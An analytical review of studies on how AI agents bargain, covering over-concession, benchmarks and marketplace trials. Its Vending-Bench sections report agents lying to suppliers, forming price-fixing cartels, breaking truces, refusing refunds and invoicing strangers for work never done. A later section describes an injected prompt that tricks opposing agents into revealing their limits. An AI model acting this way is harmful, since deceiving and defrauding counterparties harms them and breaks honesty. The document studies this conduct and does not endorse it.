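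The flagship models were also post-trained as assistants, yet they made no such deals. Missing ability explains this much better than eagerness to please, unless the developers of the newer models had also trained them to be less eager to please. Liang and Xu point out that an agent might accept a losing deal because it miscalculated, skipped the check or disregarded the rule, and their data do not fully separate these causes.

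Capability predicted much less reliably who got the larger share. Within OpenAI's family, the more capable model did better. As a seller, GPT-5.2 left 35% of the surplus to a GPT-5-mini buyer, while GPT-5-mini left 52% to a GPT-5.2 buyer. But Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% when it sold to the other two companies' flagships. Giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason shortened its negotiations but didn't significantly change how it divided the surplus. So the study supports missing ability as an explanation for lost deals and wasted surplus more than for soft bargaining.

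### A measure that cannot detect surrender

Albayaydh and Zhao suggested that training for agreeableness might lead agents to concede too early, but their main measure could not show whether an agent had conceded too much.

In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. The first agent valued each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1, and the second had the opposite values. Their combined score is highest, at 400 points, when the first agent gets all of A and the second gets all of B. Splitting both goods evenly gives each agent 150 points, for a total of 300, or 75% of the maximum.

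If the first agent surrenders everything, the second gets 100 points from A and 200 from B, the same total of 300 as in a perfectly even split. Joint efficiency is therefore 75% in both cases.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran two fairly small Llama models, with 30 trials in each condition. In free conversation, the models' deals averaged 75% and 76% efficiency. A structured format for offers raised the larger model's average to about 83%, so the format helped it find better trades. Software that checked each message could flag offers that were worse for the sender than its previous one. Counting those flags would be close to counting concessions, but the results include no such count. Albayaydh and Zhao write that testing the RLHF explanation would need a dedicated study.

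### Whether the errors favour the counterparty

Supporters of the helpfulness view can accept that agents are poor strategists and still ask why their mistakes benefit the other side. A seller with no skill should sometimes accept $45 for an item that cost $40 and sometimes refuse a good offer of $70. If its errors nearly always favour the buyer, something other than lack of skill must be biasing them.

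Missing ability can partly explain why the errors lean toward concession, because an agent that lacks the skill of asking for something in return will give things away for nothing. Still, we would expect some errors in the other direction, and researchers do see them. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) lists both accepting deals at a loss and walking away too easily among the known failures of general-purpose models. It attributes them to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness instead of the planning that bargaining requires, so it blames both the training and the missing ability.

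Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining results cannot show whether a model's errors lean in one direction, but their auction gives an example of errors that don't. The smaller Llama model bid for an item worth 90 to it, under rules that made 90 the best bid. It bid exactly 90 only once in 30 trials, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100, but they averaged about 89. However, the bids were sealed, so the model had nobody to please.

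Cosentino and colleagues found that agents tended to accommodate the other side, mainly when selling. With both models, sellers tended to offer terms that they believed the buyer wanted. DeepSeek's buyers were accommodating too, but Qwen's buyers tended to hold back what the seller wanted. A general habit of pleasing the counterparty should have appeared in both roles with Qwen too. Selling may trigger the habit more because it resembles an assistant's usual work, but the experiment did not test this.

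Some of this apparent accommodation may come from how it was measured. An offer counted as accommodating if it fell in the half of the agent's permitted range that the other side would prefer. Sellers could propose $25,000 to $55,000 and buyers $20,000 to $45,000, so an offer of $36,000 would count as accommodating from either. A separate measure of how offers changed from turn to turn avoids this problem, and it also showed sellers getting little or nothing in return for their concessions. The prompts may also have contributed, because they told both sides that making a deal was important and that any deal above their limit was better than none.

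In Liang and Xu's experiments, all nine models moved towards an even split, so the stronger side conceded too much and the weaker side got more than theory predicts. Buyers in a weak position got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. Buyers in a strong position got 71%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium.

Liang and Xu argue that a universal explanation based on RLHF "does not fit", because OpenAI's models favoured sellers, Google's split roughly evenly and Alibaba's favoured buyers. This is good evidence against a shared tendency to favour buyers, but weaker evidence against a habit of yielding to the other side, because when a model bargains with itself, both sides would yield and the effects would largely cancel out. As Liang and Xu recognise, differences in post-training could also explain why the companies' models differ.

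*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the cancelling problem by testing 13 models against a program that does not yield out of habit. The program has a hidden reservation price and follows fixed rules for making and accepting offers. All the models except GPT-4o-mini closed more than 90% of the possible deals, but these twelve earned only 57–77% of what a near-optimal reference strategy would have. They lost little by being too stubborn and a lot by accepting worse prices than they needed to, so their errors clearly favoured the counterparty.

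Even so, much of it seems to have come from missing information. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.7 the program's actual limit, urgency and bargaining stance, it matched the reference strategy. A model with a strong tendency to please should have kept giving money away even after learning how much it could get. GPT-4o-mini gained little from the same information, which suggests that the model lacked the skill to use it.

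Missing information also does not explain the effect of tone. All 13 models earned less when the program's messages gave reliable hints about its attitude, although those hints should have helped. The researchers found that warm messages led agents to concede too much, as one would expect if helpfulness training causes the concessions. The average loss was at most 6.3% of the surplus, so tone probably explains only a small part of the shortfall.

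## The view that agents are as soft or as hard as their goal and setting make them

Models that went through much the same post-training as the soft shopkeepers have also lied to suppliers, double-crossed rivals and refused refunds when their whole task was to finish a year with as much money as possible. On this view, an agent pursues whatever goal its prompt sets and adapts to whoever it faces, and assistant training doesn't leave it with a lasting tendency to concede. The same model could therefore concede easily to friendly colleagues and be ruthless with competitors.

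If that is right, the same model should concede easily under some goals and settings and not under others. Most of the evidence comes from a simulated business in which the only goal is to make money.

### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco to run for a simulated year. The model searches for wholesalers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the location. If it fails to pay the fee for more than 10 days in a row, the run ends early. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

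Some suppliers are honest but still try to get as much as they can. Others quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after getting an order. Deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The prompt tells the model that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts.

The simulated customers' purchases depend on things like price, season and weather. They don't haggle for discounts as the office shop's customers did, so the benchmark mostly tests how the agent bargains as a buyer. That bargaining matters a good deal for profit. If a machine sells 5,000 cans a year at $2.00 each, an agent that pays $1.50 per can makes $2,500, and one that pays $0.55 makes $7,250.

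Among the earlier models, GPT-5.1 paid too much for its stock and paid unreliable suppliers in advance. Gemini 3 Pro, facing a price of $1.50 a can, pushed for $0.50 to $0.60, which shows that a model trained as an assistant can bargain hard. But both models had the same goal and the same kind of suppliers, so something else must explain why only GPT-5.1 was soft.

### Price-fixing in the arena

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

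In an arena game in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel, Claude World reports. It also falsely told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut. In its review of the year, it listed refusing refunds among its successes. Futurism reports that it steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and charged a mark-up to a competitor that was desperate for stock. In another arena game, GLM-5, a Chinese model, posed as another agent's teammate.

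In the best-known episode, from July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed to sell drinks that each bought for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch).

Suppose 300 customers split evenly between three machines charging $2.15. Each machine earns $0.65 on 100 bottles, or $65. If one machine cuts its price to $2.14, attracts every customer and has enough stock to serve them, it earns $0.64 on 300 bottles, or $192, and the other two earn nothing. An agent that cares only about its own balance therefore does best by breaking the agreement while the others keep it.

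TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol, the GPT model, and one for Kimi, and that Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six games. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi and said nothing about it for a week. Sol nevertheless finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. The higher figure often cited for Opus 5, $11,182, is its average when it ran a machine alone.

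Five days before these results came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings can be true if the model's behaviour depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic tested it in its standard audits, and Andon Labs tested it in a contest for money. The two may also have counted different things as deception.

The setting includes whether the agent thinks the people it deals with are real. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, reasoned in one run that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. A model that is harsh towards people it thinks are fictional might be gentler with real people.

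One trial with real money suggests that the harshness also occurs outside simulations. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. The models responded differently to this same instruction. Within 72 hours Qwen 3.8 had invoiced strangers for $12,431 of work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. The company voided the invoices. But almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and together they earned nothing.

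### Lying without rivals

Competition might be causing this behaviour. Andon Labs can check, because it runs the same models both alone and against each other. In September 2026 it tested three new models, and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of them colluded and all of them lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

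In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another solo run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

These runs had no competitors, so competition isn't necessary for an agent to deceive a counterparty, though a price cartel does require competitors.

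Lying and bargaining well are also different skills, as the averages from the solo runs suggest:

| Model | Balance after a year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined or proposed cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, refused most refunds |
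| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | Paid about 40% more for the same goods |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, rejected collusion |

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a post from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead by mid-November with $16,484. A strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times as much, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra's result shows that an agent can serve its principal well without cheating anyone, so a firm that wants a less concessive agent doesn't have to accept a dishonest one.

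### When agents ask for too much

Vending-Bench changes many things at once. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) kept the goal fixed, always instructing agents to maximise their own gains, and changed what the agents knew. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

One of their games was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer submits one bid and each seller one asking price, all at the same time and with no chance to revise. The highest bid is paired with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair trades halfway between its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and trading stops at the first pair whose bid is too low.

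Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $40. If the buyer bids $65 and the seller asks $55, they trade at $60 and gain $20 each. If the buyer holds out for a bargain at $50 and the seller asks $70, they lose the whole $40 surplus because both conceded too little to make a trade.

Under "coarse" information the agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Under "full" information they knew the exact figures. Across 30 markets, the share of the possible gains that they realised fell:

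| Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

With full information, sellers on all ten models set their asking prices further above their costs, and buyers on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash bid further below their values. The auction still matched the right buyers and sellers. With Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs it formed could have produced more than 99% of the possible gains if they had all traded.

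This is evidence against the view that assistants are soft by nature, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the auction has no conversation and the agents had nobody to please. The same is true of the sealed bids in Albayaydh and Zhao's auction.

In another of the games, which did involve conversation, two agents held different amounts of two goods and had up to eight messages to arrange a swap. Erdogan and colleagues called a counteroffer extractive if it raised the proposer's gain while lowering both the other side's gain and the total. In markets where the second agent had more scope for this, GPT-6 Sol made an average of 0.63 extractive counteroffers per negotiation when the agents knew only how the other side ranked the goods, and 1.50 when they knew the exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by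 22.5. So at least some assistants bargain harder in conversation when they have better information.

Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, made extractive counteroffers under both conditions, but with exact values it also found better swaps, and both sides ended up with more.

The effect of the setting is clearest in the simplest game, where a buyer and a seller bargain over one price. When the limit was two messages, one agent made an offer and the other could only accept or reject it. With full information, GPT-5.1 sellers kept 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did.

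Accepting 0.4% was sound play from a terrible position, because GPT-5.1 would otherwise have got nothing, but the second figure alone would make it look hopelessly soft. With six messages, the two shares were closer, at 74.5% and 32.6%. The agent that started still had the last offer, and GPT-5.1 often waited for it. It made an offer at that final opportunity in 57% of negotiations with full information, compared with 17% with coarse information. In about three quarters of those final offers under full information, it demanded more than it had before.

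The split depended on the model as well as on position. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 had the same goal, facts and rules. With full information and six messages, Opus 5.5 tended towards fairly even splits, while Grok 4.7 sellers who moved first still took 98.7%.

### Hard on rivals, soft on suppliers

How a model behaves in a cartel is a poor guide to how it will treat a supplier. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Opus 4.8 fixed prices with its competitors and threatened them with a price war if they cheated. It also kept its Coke well above their price even after sales had stopped, which isn't how a seller eager to please would behave. Yet it sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did. In one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

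Weak memory may account for some of this. Opus 4.8 did better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort. The company hypothesizes that long reasoning had filled the model's context, so it had to compress its history more often and forgot things. This explanation attributes the behavior to a lack of ability. An Andon Labs co-founder, quoted by Backlist, also pointed to poor robustness against adversarial agents, which Anthropic had acknowledged in the model's system card.

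Fable 5.2 shows a different mixture, of suspicion and weak bargaining. It recognised the benchmark and remembered reading the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a set-up, and it mistook customers' complaints for test questions. But 新智元 reports that it haggled poorly and placed orders too small to ever qualify for wholesale prices.

The cartels are hard to interpret. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in five arena games, Fable 5 was the only agent to start one, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. This behavior could be ruthless, but an agent that accepts a rival's proposal may be doing what an agreeable assistant does with a user's. Joining can also be sensible, since everyone earns more while the price floor holds. Acceptance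 alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent is greedy or compliant.

The agent's next actions are more informative. A calculating member would watch its rivals' prices and respond when they cheat, as Opus 4.8 did with its threats, while an accommodating one would keep to the agreement even as others undercut it. Kimi K3 may have been accommodating. It broke only one truce, spent a week facing cheaper rivals without being told that its deal with Opus 5 was off, and finished with less than half as much money as either competitor. But it may also just have been the worst of the three at running a business.

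### Which causes the runs varied

The newer models are often harder than the ones that ran the first office shops, but they also worked under different prompts and in different settings. The difference could come from the model, the instruction to maximise profit, the competition, or some combination of these.

Andon Labs varied the model most thoroughly. In its solo runs, dozens of models faced the same task, and they differed widely in the prices they paid, the lies they told and the money they made, so goal and setting can't fully explain how the agents behaved. The arena comparisons isolate the model's effect less well, because the opponents change too. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, though it was playing against two models that didn't collude.

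Each model also has its own post-training, and Andon Labs thinks that models misbehave when their training environment has rewarded it. If so, the hard bargainers may have learned from newer training to pursue a score, as well as or instead of pleasing a user.

The arena also differed from the solo runs in having competitors, which made collusion possible. Lying to suppliers did not require competition, since it happened in the solo runs.

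Nobody varied the instruction to make a profit. Every agent in Vending-Bench received it, and so, in milder terms, did the soft shopkeeper in Project Vend, so telling an agent to make money is not enough to make it hard. The best evidence that the goal matters still comes from Andon Labs' office machines, where staff observed, without a control group, that reminding an agent of its profit target made it firmer.

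The missing experiment would run one model through the same simulated year under two prompts, one with the bank balance as the only score and one with an instruction to run a solvent business, and compare what the model pays for a can of soda. It would cost little by the standards of this work, and it would be better with customers who write in to ask for discounts. Experiments that retrain agents to bargain for profit can then vary the training and keep the prompt fixed.

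## The view that accommodating agents often bargain well

Some of what looks like weakness in AI agents may be good bargaining, although the explanations so far mostly assume that conceding easily is a fault. A seller who lowers the price often earns more than one who holds out, because a lower price makes a sale more likely.

### When the lower price earns more

Suppose an item cost the seller $40 and a buyer hesitates at $70. If the seller holds, the buyer has a 40% chance of accepting and otherwise leaves. If the seller drops to $60, the chance rises to 80%. The expected gains are:

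hold at $70: 0.4 × ($70 − $40) = $12

concede to $60: 0.8 × ($60 − $40) = $16

Conceding earns $4 more on average, although each sale brings in $10 less. A sale at $60 makes two-thirds as much profit as a sale at $70, so conceding pays only if it makes a sale more than 1.5 times as likely.

| Chance of a sale at $70 | Expected gain from holding | Chance needed at $60 to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6 | 30% |
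| 40% | $12 | 60% |
| 60% | $18 | 90% |
| 70% | $21 | 105% (impossible) |

In the original example, holding at $70 becomes the better choice if the chance of a sale at $60 is below 60%, or if the chance at $70 is above about 53%. If the buyer is more than two-thirds likely to pay $70, dropping to $60 earns less on average even if it guarantees the sale.

Avoiding delay can also justify a concession. Liang and Xu scored their agents partly on how much surplus was left after a deduction for each extra round. If waiting a round reduces the gain by a tenth, $20 now is better than $22 a round later, which is worth only $19.80.

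A concession may also bring a customer back. Giving a $10 discount to someone who would have paid full price pays for itself if it adds at least 50 percentage points to the chance of a later sale that earns $20. That is a lot to expect from one discount, but a shop with loyal customers might earn the $10 back over many visits.

Being outbargained can also add little to the price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes retail price negotiations in which buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have if the two agents had been equally capable. But 2% of the price can be a large part of the surplus. If a buyer would pay up to $1,000 and the seller would accept $950, an extra $20 is 40% of the $50 they are bargaining over.

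### MIT's negotiation competition

The best evidence that accommodating agents do well comes from a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. The 278 entrants ranged from novices to experienced negotiators. Each wrote a prompt telling an agent how to negotiate, and every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

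In the first round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the second, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each exercise, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, so no agent could do well just by drawing easy opponents. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

GPT-4.5 gave each prompt two scores from 0 to 100, one for warmth (being friendly and showing understanding of the other side's needs) and one for dominance (being firm and pressing one's own interests). A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and those scores largely matched the model's.

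Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises. They also earned more on average when failed negotiations counted as failures, but they usually earned less from each deal they closed. These are the estimated effects of scoring 50 points higher on warmth, with dominance held constant:

| Exercise | Agent's average result | Agent's result per closed deal | Counterparty's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
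| Table | +$6 | −$6 | +$14 |
| Chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) | +$5 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | −33 points | +149 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points | +325 points |

The pattern resembles the $60 price in the example, where the seller earns less per sale but makes enough extra sales to earn more overall. But the last column shows that in every exercise, the counterparty gained more from an agent's warmth than the agent did.

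Dominance had no significant effect on the rate of agreement. It raised the average result significantly only for the chair, by about $3 for every 50 points of dominance. Among closed deals, it added about $4 on the chair and 28 points on the employment contract. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse, but according to the paper's estimates, cold prompts were the ones that lost deals, whether or not they were dominant.

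After each negotiation, the agents also rated their satisfaction with the outcome, the process and the relationship. Average ratings were between 4.4 and 5.1, and counterparties' ratings were roughly a quarter to half a point higher for every 50 points of warmth in the other agent. Almost all of this increase came from reaching a deal at all. Among closed deals, the same difference in warmth raised satisfaction by at most 0.02 points.

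Warmth and dominance together explained only about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from one negotiation to the next. The entrants also wrote their own prompts, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how much care went into them. Many entrants didn't expect warmth to help. Those who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing their first results.

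The competition is better evidence about instructions than about training, because Vaccaro and colleagues told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, which made it follow the entrants' prompts more closely. But in Project Deal, an Anthropic marketplace trial, telling agents to bargain aggressively had little effect.

The results may also overstate how much warmth would help a newer agent. On average, the agents reached a deal in only 63–75% of negotiations, depending on the exercise, so they had many more deals to gain. An agent that already closes more than 90% of possible deals, as most of the models in TERMS-Bench did, can gain few more by being more accommodating.

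### Generous offers among copies of the same model

An experiment with older models also found that agents that tend to concede can do as well as people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player started with 10 chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players took turns proposing three swaps each, which the other two could accept or decline.

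The researchers ran the game with 216 people, paid according to their gains, and then ran it again from the same starting positions with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from May 2024. They also wrote a Bayesian agent, a program that estimates the other players' values and updates its estimates whenever someone accepts or declines an offer. It proposes the swap with the highest expected gain, much as the seller in the example compares $12 with $16.

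These are the results with three colours:

| Players | Group's share of the best possible total gain | Proposer's gain per accepted swap | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o's total did not differ significantly from the human total, but GPT-4o reached it by making generous offers that other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave and were often refused, yet they gained the most.

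This only partly supports the case for accommodation. Each group contained only one type of player, so whatever one GPT-4o agent gave away, another received, and the giver's loss didn't show in the group's total. A Bayesian agent might have taken much more from a GPT-4o agent than another GPT-4o agent did, but the two types never played each other. On the other hand, refusing in this game meant losing only a turn, whereas a customer who is refused may leave the shop. The Bayesian agents' success therefore doesn't show that holding out would work as well in a shop.

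Some of the models' offers were bad. The prompt told them to make as much money as possible and never to propose a swap that lost money, but in games with two chip colours, Gemini's accepted proposals lost it an average of about $0.31 each. Agents also missed better opportunities by trading too early. In one game the researchers used as an illustration, a player gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips, then had too few left to accept an offer worth $2.00 on the next turn.

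Qian and colleagues suspect that training on cooperative dialogues contributed to the generous offers, along with caution and an aversion to unequal outcomes, but did not test these causes. More recent agents bargain better. *PieArena Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* reports that its agents outperformed trained business students.

### Friendly words and lower prices

An agent that cuts its price loses the principal money, but one that is only warm in tone does not. Three sample negotiations over a chair from the MIT competition show the difference. In each, if there was no deal, the seller could sell the chair to a store for $40 and the buyer could buy a similar one for $120.

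An agent called Mr. Nice Guy scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. It asked for $100. The buyer mentioned the $120 chair and asked for a price closer to that, which taken literally meant paying more. Mr. Nice Guy cut its price to $90, then $85, and then accepted $80 "as a gesture of goodwill".

Therapist 2.0 was just as warm, but scored 85 for dominance. It was prompted to build rapport, open with an extreme offer and use whatever it learned to get a better price. It started at $150, sympathised with a different buyer's tight budget, and sold the chair with a small cushion for $126, more than the buyer would have paid at the store.

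An agent named The Art of the Deal, which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth, called its buyer's offers laughable. It turned down $125, held out for $140 and lost the sale, so its principal got the store's $40 instead. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it.

These are single conversations with different buyers, but they show that an agent can be friendly without accepting a low price. A defence of accommodating agents has to justify the lower price as well as the kind words.

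Conceding can also become unprofitable once the other side expects it. Suppose 100 buyers each want an item that costs the seller $40. Forty would pay $70 or more, and another forty would pay $60 but not $70. A seller who never moves from $70 earns $1,200. One who starts at $70 and drops to $60 for anyone who refuses earns $2,000, as long as buyers accept any price they are willing to pay. If buyers learn to refuse the first price, all eighty pay $60 and the seller earns $1,600, still more than by holding firm. But if the seller also drops to $50 for anyone who refuses $60, buyers will learn to wait for that. Even if all 100 then buy, the seller earns only $1,000.

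Qian and colleagues warn that people may bargain more aggressively once they realise they are dealing with a model that concedes easily. In the MIT competition, an agent called Inject+Voss exploited its opponents more directly. It asked them to list their offers, including their best and final one, and assured them that it would not see the answers. One buyer's agent replied that it would go up to $120, and Inject+Voss immediately accepted that price. Inject+Voss came second for value claimed, though its opponents were among the least satisfied.

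### How to tell whether a concession was a mistake

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measured how rigidly bargainers held their positions in a numbers-only negotiation. People scored 0.60–0.65, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04, which the paper interprets as a tendency to yield too early. But these scores don't show what a firmer agent would have earned.

An observer needs to know the reservation prices, how each possible offer would change the chance of agreement, and whether the two sides will deal again. A concession is a mistake if:

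q × (g − c) + F < p × g

g is the principal's gain from a deal on the old terms, c is the size of the concession, p is the chance of a deal without the concession, and q is the chance with it. F is the expected change in profit from future dealings, which can be negative if the concession teaches the customer to haggle. In the first example, the left side is $16 and the right side is $12, so conceding was correct. If the buyer had been 60% likely to pay $70, the right side would have been $18, and the concession would have been a mistake unless it brought in at least $2 of future profit.

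The principal's own reservation price is the easiest to find, and even that figure changes how demanding an offer looks. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* measures an opening offer by dividing it by the agent's reservation price. A seller who asks $76 for an item that cost $40 scores 1.9, but one who asks $76 for an item that cost $70 scores only about 1.1.

Sometimes this price is enough to show that a deal was a mistake. Stanford HAI describes an agent that paid $900 for an iPhone for a buyer with a $500 budget. If $500 was really the most the buyer would pay, the purchase was a mistake, no matter how likely the seller was to refuse a lower offer. Similarly, only the prospect of future business could justify Claudius giving away a tungsten cube, since it earned nothing from the cube itself.

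When an agent stays within its own limit, whether it conceded too much depends on the other party's limit. Mr. Nice Guy sold for $80, twice what the store would have paid, so its principal gained from the deal. But its buyer had just pointed to a chair at $120, so cutting the price below $100 was probably a mistake. The discounts Claudius gave on items still priced above cost are harder to judge, because Anthropic did not report how many of those customers would have paid full price.

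Repeated experiments can estimate p and q, but F is harder to estimate. The MIT competition could not measure it because the agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that warmth might matter more, or work differently, between agents that remember each other.

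## Whether agents yield to other AI agents as they do to people

In the office shops, nearly everyone who talked an agent into a discount was human. If training teaches agents to please whoever messages them, they should concede just as readily to other AI agents. If it teaches them something narrower, such as keeping human customers happy, they should bargain harder with other AI agents than with people.

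### The AI manager

Seymour Cash, the AI manager that Anthropic added to its office shop, dealt mainly with Claudius, the AI shopkeeper. Its job was to put pressure on Claudius. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius reported back in a Slack channel for the two agents. Claudius had to ask Seymour Cash when it wanted to be lenient with a customer.

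The manager cut discounts sharply, but the refunds showed that it was not strict. Anthropic found that the manager refused more than a hundred requests for leniency and granted about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money in spite of its manager.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that one agent was yielding to the other. A customer whose order never arrives should get a refund, and if Claudius mostly forwarded such requests, a strict manager would have approved them too. Anthropic did not report how a human manager would have judged the same requests.

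The two agents also ran on the same model, which makes the rate harder to interpret. Suppose this model finds 80 out of 100 customer requests reasonable, and Claudius forwards those 80 to the manager. The manager would approve 64 of them, or 80%, if it judged each one afresh with the same leniency, and all 80 if it shared every one of Claudius's judgments. A rate of 89% could therefore occur without the manager trying to please Claudius, either because a very lenient model judged the requests afresh or because a stricter one mostly agreed with itself.

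Their overnight conversations are better evidence that agents can be agreeable without a human audience. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been chatting all night, exchanging ever grander praise and musing about "eternal transcendence". But the agents could praise each other without conceding anything, and more aggressive prompting eventually stopped some of this behaviour. The manager and the shopkeeper also worked for the same business, so they were not on opposite sides of a deal.

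### A market with agents on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents bargained for different people over real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's San Francisco employees for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents posted listings and haggled over Slack, and no human approved the deals. They agreed on 186 sales, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

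Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, only one of which counted. In that version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about the difference. Since many items sold in more than one version, Anthropic could compare the prices the same item sold for with different agents.

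Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item than Haiku sellers did, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so each difference was worth 12–13% of a typical sale. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. Adding the two price effects together gives an estimate for each pairing:

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Price compared with Haiku selling to Haiku |
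|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | – |
| Opus | Haiku | +$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.45 |
| Opus | Opus | +$0.23 |

When both sides improve, the price hardly moves. A market full of equally soft agents could therefore have similar prices to a market full of equally firm ones. For the same reason, we can't tell from the participants' fairness ratings whether the agents conceded too easily. The ratings averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other) and were almost identical for deals made by Opus and by Haiku.

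People with the weaker agent often did not notice that they had done worse. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. For the same item, the buyer's model made a difference of only $2.45, so much of the remaining $3.10 probably arose because the two groups bought different items.

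Some of Haiku's losses also came before any bargaining. An Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, attracted several interested buyers and sold it for $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. The asking prices account for $20 of the $30 gap, and that part was a pricing mistake rather than a concession.

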